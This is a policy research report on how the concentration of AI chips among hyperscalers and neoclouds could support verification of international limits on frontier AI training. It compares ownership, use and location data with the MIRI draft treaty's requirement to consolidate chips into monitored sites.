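# Hyperscaler concentration of AI compute as a foundation for verification

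## AI chips, cloud companies and what an agreement would need to verify

Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of the drafts depend on governments knowing where the relevant chips are, and at least one would require the chips to be moved to declared, monitored sites. If a few companies have already gathered most of the chips for business reasons, part of that requirement may be redundant, and governments may be able to count some of the chips from company records. How far this is true depends on the hardware and on what one state would have to prove to another.

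### AI chips and how to measure them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models in bulk. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. Developers use large numbers of them to run research experiments, train models (adjusting a model's internal numbers against large amounts of data) and run the finished models for users, which is called inference. "Compute" is the usual word for the capacity of these chips.

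The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP/s measures computing speed in operations per second. An agreement can cap either the total FLOP used to train a model or the FLOP/s of a computing site.

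Training runs of this size need many chips. An Nvidia H100, the field's usual reference chip, might sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, well below its advertised peak. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 800 years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would finish it in 29 days if the work divided perfectly. On the same assumption, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results continually, so developers usually cluster them in large data centers with very fast links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It adds that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, were already nearing hundreds of thousands of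 chips in early 2025.

Some chips are several times faster than others, so a raw count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's public dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, therefore converts every model of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion divides the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion leaves out memory, bandwidth and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A declaration to a verifier should list physical chips by model rather than H100e, because an inspector can count chips and read their serial numbers but can only calculate H100e.

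### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and their tenants

"Hyperscalers" usually means Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle, which Epoch AI includes in its ownership estimates. These companies rent chips to outside customers over the internet (the cloud business), supply chips to their own AI laboratories, and run AI inside products such as search and advertising. The mix differs a good deal between them. Meta has no cloud division, while Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips.

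Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The distinction between hyperscalers and neoclouds is not always clear, since Microsoft takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, and Meta has signed cloud deals with both Google and CoreWeave.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of the compute they used as of early 2026. OpenAI rented primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic primarily from Amazon and Google. An owner's records can therefore show that 50,000 chips are in a certain building while a different company decides what those chips compute. Epoch AI has a separate dataset, *AI Chip Users*, that covers who uses the chips.

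### Why verification proposals start from chips

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, summarizes the case for starting with chips. The board's scientists advise the UN but do not speak for it. The brief describes compute as necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Each of these properties is a matter of degree and can weaken.

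Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute to train, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. But better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations, and newer chips pack more operations into less space. A fixed limit on FLOP or on the number of chips therefore does less to restrict capability each year. Baker and colleagues think such limits probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but that verification can be used to monitor the newest capabilities long enough for others to prepare defenses. In its *Summary* of March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt to frontier development, similarly treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

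Large data centers are easier to detect because tens of thousands of chips need a large power supply and a conspicuous cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is hiding them, though they note that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis. At much smaller data centers, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Distributed training makes detection harder still, because a developer could split a large run among many sites that each look unremarkable. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers.

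A resource is excludable if someone can withhold it. Chips are excludable because a government can block their export, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could get around such controls by smuggling chips or renting data-center capacity in another jurisdiction. Renting is harder for customs officers to police because no chip crosses a border and the transaction may be legal.

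A verifier can measure compute by counting chips, adding up their speeds and checking how many are linked together. Deciding which processors to count is harder. MIRI considers most ordinary processors and most GPUs outside data centers too weak to need monitoring for now, and expects states to revise that threshold as algorithms improve. A count also measures only capacity, not use, because the same rack can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

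The fifth property, concentration, applies to both ownership and manufacturing. Only a few companies have the computing power to develop frontier AI, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes approximately 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Concentrated manufacturing helps a verifier track new chips as they leave the factory, but it does little to locate chips that left three years ago. Concentrated ownership helps more with those older chips. It is arguably also the least secure of the five properties, because it reflects who could afford to buy chips in recent years, and those owners can sell them.

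Other inputs are worse by most of these criteria. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead of compute. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so tracking either would require a more intrusive search.

### Verifying the stock and verifying the use

Verification proposals usually begin with declarations, in which a party reports what it has and how it uses it. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use, and verification divides the same way. Stock verification establishes how many AI chips a party has and where they are, while use verification establishes what the declared chips are doing.

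Stock verification is the easier of the two to start. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras with existing technology, whereas many methods for checking use need years of development. Stock verification also exposes less, because a declaration of ownership reveals where data centers are, while a declaration of use may contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code, an AI company's core property. Knowing the locations could help an adversary choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

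Both kinds of checking are used in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data center shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. For example, 100,000 declared chips running for 30 days produce 72 million chip-hours. If a verifier can confirm what the chips did in 95% of that time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At the training speed assumed earlier, those hours are worth about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the rule. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The unexplained hours would be enough to exceed the first limit but not the others, at least within one month. The calculation starts from the number of declared chips, so it misses any undeclared ones.

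### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. It is complete if it contains everything that the party had to declare.

Suppose a state declares four data centers holding 200,000 AI chips, and inspectors visit all four and find 200,000 chips of the models listed. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the state also has an undeclared fifth site with 20,000 chips that a ministry bought through a trading firm. Counting more carefully at the four sites would not have revealed the fifth. The inspectors would have needed other evidence, such as delivery records from chipmakers showing that 220,000 chips entered the country.

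The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from nuclear safeguards. For two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, until in 1991 they uncovered a hidden nuclear program in Iraq. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began a program to strengthen its ability to verify both. That effort led in 1997 to a model protocol that gives inspectors access to more information and more places.

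For AI, completeness has two parts. Baker and colleagues ask a verifier to rule out undeclared clusters of chips and also undeclared uses of declared clusters. They argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a party that wants to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If inspectors would catch a false chip count 95% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time, the cheater builds the hidden cluster, and raising the first figure to 99% changes nothing. (This is a simplification, since small violations along several routes could add up to a large one.)

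A cloud company's records can help show that a country has declared that company's chips correctly. They are weaker evidence that the declaration is complete, because a complete declaration must also cover everyone else's chips.

### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is the time a party needs, once it starts to violate an agreement, to reach the forbidden capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, uses the term more narrowly for the time between a group's first attempt at a superintelligence and its success. Detection time is the time other parties need to notice the violation, though the IAEA uses the phrase for the time available for detection. For an agreement to hold, detection time plus response time must be shorter than breakout time. Wasil and colleagues set the same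 requirement when they call for warnings to arrive before a violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

Nuclear inspectors work from reference figures. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon, and estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, compared with 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Estimates like these determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kilograms, as the thousandfold spread in the proposed training bans suggests. If an agreement banned runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier arithmetic implies that a party with its code and data ready could complete one in 29 days on 10,000 hidden chips, or in about three days on 100,000. Annual inspections would be too slow in either case, though failed runs and experiments would make a real attempt take longer.

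Two arrangements could in principle make an agreement easier to verify. Under commercial concentration, AI chips accumulate in a few companies' hands through ordinary business. Under mandated consolidation, the law requires AI chips to be placed in declared, monitored facilities. Both could leave the same chips in the same buildings, but under commercial concentration the owner may move them, sell them or decline to discuss them. The central question is whether commercial concentration can replace the legal duty, wholly or in part. That depends on how good a count of chips the hyperscalers and neoclouds could supply, and on how much an honest count would still miss among state-owned machines, smuggled chips and clusters too small or too well hidden to notice.

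## How concentrated AI compute is, by owner, user and place

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The series starts in 2024 because the dataset includes Google's TPUs only from 2023 onward, and totals based on less than a year of purchases are unstable. It stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not yet final. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), published in September, still uses ownership figures from the end of 2025.

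These figures go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests similar growth for 2026. If that happens, the chips counted in the 71% will make up about 24% of the world's AI compute by the end of that year.

### Who owns the chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The table divides that total by owner, using rounded Epoch AI estimates. Each share is the owner's amount divided by 20 million, and the last row is the remainder.

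| Owner | AI compute, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1.0 | 5% |
| Other | about 3.3 | 17% |

Google owns the most AI compute because it designs its own chips. TPUs make up about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100e, while the other four hyperscalers have bought mostly Nvidia chips. The five own around 60% of Nvidia chips. Their share of all AI compute is higher partly because it includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which through 2025 went almost entirely to the companies that designed them.

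The row for China covers companies based in mainland China and does not show whether the government owns them. It includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought in another 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. The last row of the table probably already includes those chips, since Nvidia recorded their sale and the estimate assumes that the buyers were not its largest customers.

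There is no full breakdown of that last row. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group of owners after the hyperscalers. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger ones, and there are dozens more. Other owners include companies that want their own chips for control or privacy, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Some neoclouds take part in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025.

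A sixth of the total may sound like a manageable remainder, but 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and 3.3 million H100e is 330 times that. Complete records from the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI would cover 78% of the world's AI compute and none of these chips. (Most of them are presumably in smaller groups or busy with other work, so this is an upper limit on the number of such clusters.)

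### Why some figures are lower than 71%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the dataset's launch post, now gives the hyperscalers' share of AI compute as over 70%. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Most of the difference between the two 2026 figures seems to come from a double-counting error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. The dataset had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without properly subtracting them from "Other", which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. Correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million H100e raises the share of the five companies, which own 14.2 million, from 68% to 71%.

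The other figure of around 60%, for the five companies' share of Nvidia chips, measures something different and does not conflict with the 71%.

### How the estimates are made

Hyperscalers rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's sales. It first estimates the total number of chips from Nvidia's revenue and average prices, then estimates the hyperscalers' share from Nvidia's statements about how much of its data-center revenue comes from its biggest customers.

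Those statements appear to cover different groups of companies. For the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia said "large cloud service providers" brought in about 50% of data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said "hyperscalers" brought in slightly over 50%, and its finance chief said this meant the top five customers, so Meta was now included. Together, the two figures imply that the five companies' share of new sales fell from about 60% to the low 50s.

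The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, compared with 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers supplied about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so 19% of the total equals roughly 21% of data-center revenue.

Epoch AI used capital spending to check its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data-center sales. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling share of Meta's capital spending while it was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta but leases its buildings, which leaves more of the money for chips. Oracle's estimated share for 2025 is 7–8%.

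A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the model multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by a factor of 1.03 to 1.06.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs, such as total sales and each company's share. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI's interval is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google's whole fleet and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta's.

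Epoch AI treats other chips more simply, crediting all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group. It divides AMD's chips using a single set of 2024 estimates from Omdia, which attributed about half of AMD's main AI chip to Meta and about 30% to Microsoft. Its estimate for xAI comes from the capacity of the company's two large data centers near Memphis. CoreWeave is the best documented, because it is a publicly traded company that does little except rent out AI chips. It has disclosed its chip count for some years and its power capacity for others, and the interval for its fleet is only about 3% either way.

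The intervals allow for uncertain inputs, but not for errors like the double-counting of Oracle's chips or a bad inference about which inputs to use. In March 2026, for example, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the earlier number from Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, and based the new one on volumes that Amazon had disclosed. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the change removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, equivalent to two-thirds of Oracle's fleet. This is decent evidence that company records would improve on outside estimates, at least if the companies report honestly.

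### Chips that are sold but not running

The ownership figures count a chip when its maker records the sale. The first buyer is often a server assembler, so the chip may still have to be built into a server, stored and installed before it runs. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though this had fallen to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay between sale and operation is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

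An inspector who counted every running AI chip in the world on that date would therefore have found 20% to 40% fewer than chipmakers had sold, even if no one had hidden any. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million of its 5 million H100e running, a gap of about 1.6 million. A verifier would have to count chips in warehouses and at assemblers as well as in data centers, or accept a discrepancy large enough to conceal many training clusters.

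The figures exclude unsold stock. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. The dataset also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. There are far fewer of these than of Google's and Amazon's chips, but Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. Epoch AI's sales data includes chips from Cambricon, a Chinese designer, but its ownership analysis does not.

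### Owner, operator, user and location

The concentration of AI chips can be measured by owner, operator, user or location. The 71% figure covers only owners, and Epoch AI defines ownership loosely. It assigns chips to the company that seems to control them, without strict legal criteria, and warns against using the figures to value a company's assets. Chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

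The operator installs the chips, keeps them running and controls access to the machines. The operator is usually also the owner, though the building and its power supply may belong to someone else. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of Nvidia chips, puts owner and operator in one category and does not count the same chips again under tenants, which avoids the most obvious kind of double counting. However, it can't show when the owner and the operator are different companies.

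The user is the company whose programs run on the chips. A chip's user can change far more quickly than its owner, since a new rental contract is enough and no hardware has to move.

Location is the hardest of the four to determine from ownership data. The American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, and Epoch AI does not estimate which countries their chips are in. Its separate dataset of large data centers gives locations for only a minority of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing powers, now have marginal shares of AI supercomputers, and attributes this to the dominance of large American companies. It also notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because many are available remotely.

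Oracle's Chinese customers include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Oracle reportedly serves them from data centers outside China. The chips they use count as American by owner, Chinese by user, and the host country's by location. An agreement that gave each country a quota of chips would have to specify which count applied, and that would determine which government had to be responsible for ByteDance's training runs.

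### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
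| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of everything sold by then. These are estimates of operational capacity, so they are better compared with running chips. The five had 38% of running capacity if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the figure rises to 51%, but this is too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are based on the chips their parent companies own. Epoch AI had concluded in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

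Use is therefore much less concentrated than ownership. Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller AI developers, openly available models, image and video generation, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. A verifier that monitored only the leading developers would miss most of the chips that could be switched to frontier training.

The two kinds of concentration may converge. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, their share would double in two and a half years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it extrapolates from only two or three years of data.

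Estimates of use are also much less certain than estimates of ownership. Of the four large users, OpenAI has the most certain estimate because it disclosed its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e.

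The evidence for Anthropic is weaker and comes mainly from an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, but Epoch AI does not claim to have resolved it.

For Google DeepMind, the calculation multiplies Google's fleet by the portion that was running and then by DeepMind's portion of that:

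4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The estimate that DeepMind's models use 46% of Google's AI compute is mostly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the internal half, which averages to 46%. The plausible range is about a third to two-thirds. Google could presumably settle the question with its own allocation records, but outsiders have little to check such a claim against. They can, however, compare the number of TPUs Google received with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

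Even with perfect records, someone would have to decide what counts as a company's use of compute. Customers can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the models on their own chips. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which does not pay for it. The choice could shift either company's figure by 10–25%. A verifier probably cares more about who could switch the chips to training, which the model's developer may be unable to do.

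### Sites with several companies in them

A verifier could avoid most double counting by listing each chip once, by serial number, with separate entries for its owner, operator, user and location. But often no single company could fill in all four entries.

Stargate Abilene, a data-center campus in Texas, involves at least four companies. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying all of the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI apparently has no ownership stake, and estimates that the campus had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. Oracle could attest to the number and models of the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl to the building and its power supply, and OpenAI to what the chips were computing. If Oracle declared the chips it owned and OpenAI declared the chips it used, adding the two declarations would count Abilene's chips twice. If the law instead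 required declarations only from the owners of data-center sites, Crusoe could truthfully say that it owned none of the chips, and they would go undeclared.

Press reports would be a poor substitute for any of these records. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. That many GB200s would be about 1 million H100e, twice the estimate for March 2026. Epoch AI points out that they should cost only about $20 billion, so the reported sum may include other equipment or a later expansion.

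Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and rents them out to its own customers, which adds a layer between the chips' owner and their user. CoreWeave could report which chips it has set aside for Microsoft, but it may not know who the final customer is. Microsoft does, though it may have less direct knowledge of the hardware. CoreWeave's filings don't name its largest customer, which supplied 72% of its revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, but Epoch AI is almost certain that it is Microsoft. If that customer's share of CoreWeave's chips matched its 45% share of revenue, it would account for about 350,000 H100e of the fleet installed at the end of 2025. Those chips could be counted twice if both companies declared the capacity they sell.

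OpenAI rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave, so it could report two suppliers whose capacity is partly the same hardware. Nvidia reportedly runs its cloud division on chips it sold to Oracle and neoclouds and then rented back.

It is unclear who should count as the owner of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, because Meta and outside investors will own it jointly, often done through a separate company set up for one project. Epoch AI assigns chips in such ventures to the technology company that controls them, as it already does with xAI's Colossus 2, which also has outside investors. A legal duty to declare chips would need a similar rule. If it applied to chips "owned by Meta", Meta could leave out Hyperion, and the joint venture might not count as an AI company. If both had to declare, the same chips could be counted twice. Assuming Meta runs the site, it would be best placed to confirm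 what is installed and what it is used for, while the investors could confirm who has legal title. Where chips serve as collateral, lenders might offer an independent check, since they have their own reasons to want an accurate list.

Meta also rents chips from other companies, which a declaration of the chips it owns would miss. Its deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius had barely started by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s at that point, with a 25% chance that they supplied nothing yet.

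Within months, SpaceX went from using its own chips to renting them out. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips, probably also about 280,000 H100e, from October. The chips' owner and location stayed the same, so an annual declaration of ownership would show no change, even though a competing developer had taken over an entire data center. SpaceX could attest to the hardware and the rental contracts, but only Anthropic and Google could say much about what the chips were used for, and Google might be renting some of the capacity to its own cloud customers.

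Google owns more AI compute than any other company, and its deal with SpaceX also shows that ownership figures can understate how much compute a hyperscaler controls. If Google reported all the compute available to it and SpaceX reported all the chips it owned, the same 280,000 H100e would be counted twice. A law that covered only chips owned by the five hyperscalers would miss this compute, because SpaceX is not one of the five.

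Anthropic is about to own some TPUs, so the ownership figures will no longer be able to count them all as Google's. It ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. One gigawatt of these chips, the amount Broadcom has discussed for the year, would be about 600,000 chips or 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025. To account for every TPU, a verifier would then need Broadcom's delivery records and Anthropic's declaration as well as Google's inventory.

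## What mandated consolidation would require and how much the market has already done

The most detailed plan for mandated consolidation is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a shared technical body would coordinate inspections. Article V sets out where AI chips may be kept.

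### What the draft agreement requires

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect their machines, or if they work together over a network. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit, so adding a third would make all 24 chips a covered cluster.

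Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, put them in declared and monitored facilities, and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' locations, models, quantities and serial numbers, and how they are linked. The country would update it at least every 90 days. Except in emergencies, nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to consolidate further.

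Under mandated consolidation, data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could generally stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The MIRI draft gives no default for clusters between those sizes, so whether they could stay presumably depends on whether the site can be secured. The draft suggests that the US government could take chips or buildings by eminent domain, which requires compensation, or buy chips from willing owners.

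An appendix sets monitoring deadlines by cluster size. Monitoring would begin on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take up to two years. This seems inconsistent with Article V, which gives countries 120 days for every covered cluster. The longer schedule seems more realistic, and it starts with the clusters that could break the training limit fastest. However, the authors acknowledge that staging would give governments more time to hide chips.

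### Why the limit is 16 chips

The number 16 comes mostly from the two training thresholds. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and the MIRI draft assumes that a developer could sustain half of that. Sixteen chips would then need

10²² / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or 7.3 days

to reach the monitored threshold, and 100 times as long, about two years, to reach the banned one. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do a week's training that should have been reported, but would find a banned run impractical. The authors accept this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They describe 50% of peak speed as optimistic. At the slower rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the two runs would take 18 days and about five years.

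Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. A much lower limit would be harder to enforce, but the paper describes its numbers as best guesses and says the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s.

The two-year figure is reassuring only if algorithms stop improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²³, and 16 H100s could train it in 81 days. This is why the draft also restricts AI research. Without that restriction, the size limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary consumer computers.

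The calculation also assumes that owners of small clusters don't pool them. The draft prohibits networking exempt clusters together or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring, though someone would still have to notice if owners did this. Its limit on memory is meant to make training across many small sites harder.

### What commercial concentration already supplies

Mandated consolidation would do six separate jobs. Commercial concentration does some of them fairly well and others not at all.

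| Job | How the draft agreement would do it | What commercial concentration supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties to account | Governments answer for all covered clusters in their territory | Most of it, though mainly for American companies |
| Few known sites | A register, with small clusters moved into larger sites | Part: large sites, but no register |
| Access for inspectors | Continuous on-site checks | None |
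| Secure custody | Monitored sites and approval for every transfer | Part: protection against outsiders |
| Means of shutting chips off | Chips powered off if their use can't be verified | Part: control over tenants |
| Assurance that nothing lies outside | Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | None |

Commercial concentration helps verification most by limiting the number of parties to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because hardly anyone else could afford frontier training. But he was discussing runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP and above. The MIRI draft's ban begins at a hundredth of that, and far more organizations could afford runs of that size. A lower training threshold therefore gives a verifier more parties to watch, even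 if ownership of the chips doesn't change.

Large companies have also put many of their chips into large data centers, and MIRI researchers expect intelligence agencies to know where most of the biggest ones are. A verifier would still need the companies to list their data centers, including the smaller ones that it would be less likely to find itself.

Concentration reduces the number of companies that would have to admit inspectors, which could save a lot of work, but it does not guarantee access. A company can admit its own auditors and refuse a foreign inspector, and it usually has good commercial reasons to refuse. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and considers physical inspection deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

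Custody is only partly in place, because owners already guard valuable chips against thieves but a treaty would also have to guard against the owners. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only compared stickers with a list could have approved the whole site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run and looking for signs of tampering on the labels. The MIRI draft would add cameras and inspectors who stay on site, which should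 make it harder to swap machines between visits.

Cloud companies can already stop a customer's work by suspending its account or withdrawing its chips. Ansari classes this as deployable now, but it wouldn't help if the cloud company were itself the violator or its government had told it to continue. Under the MIRI draft, a facility would have to power down its chips if inspectors couldn't verify their use, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. Its commentary also argues that gathering chips together would make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. An earlier version of the commentary, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It by two MIRI researchers, says "destroy" instead of "disable". A government might reasonably see a monitored site as a convenient target.

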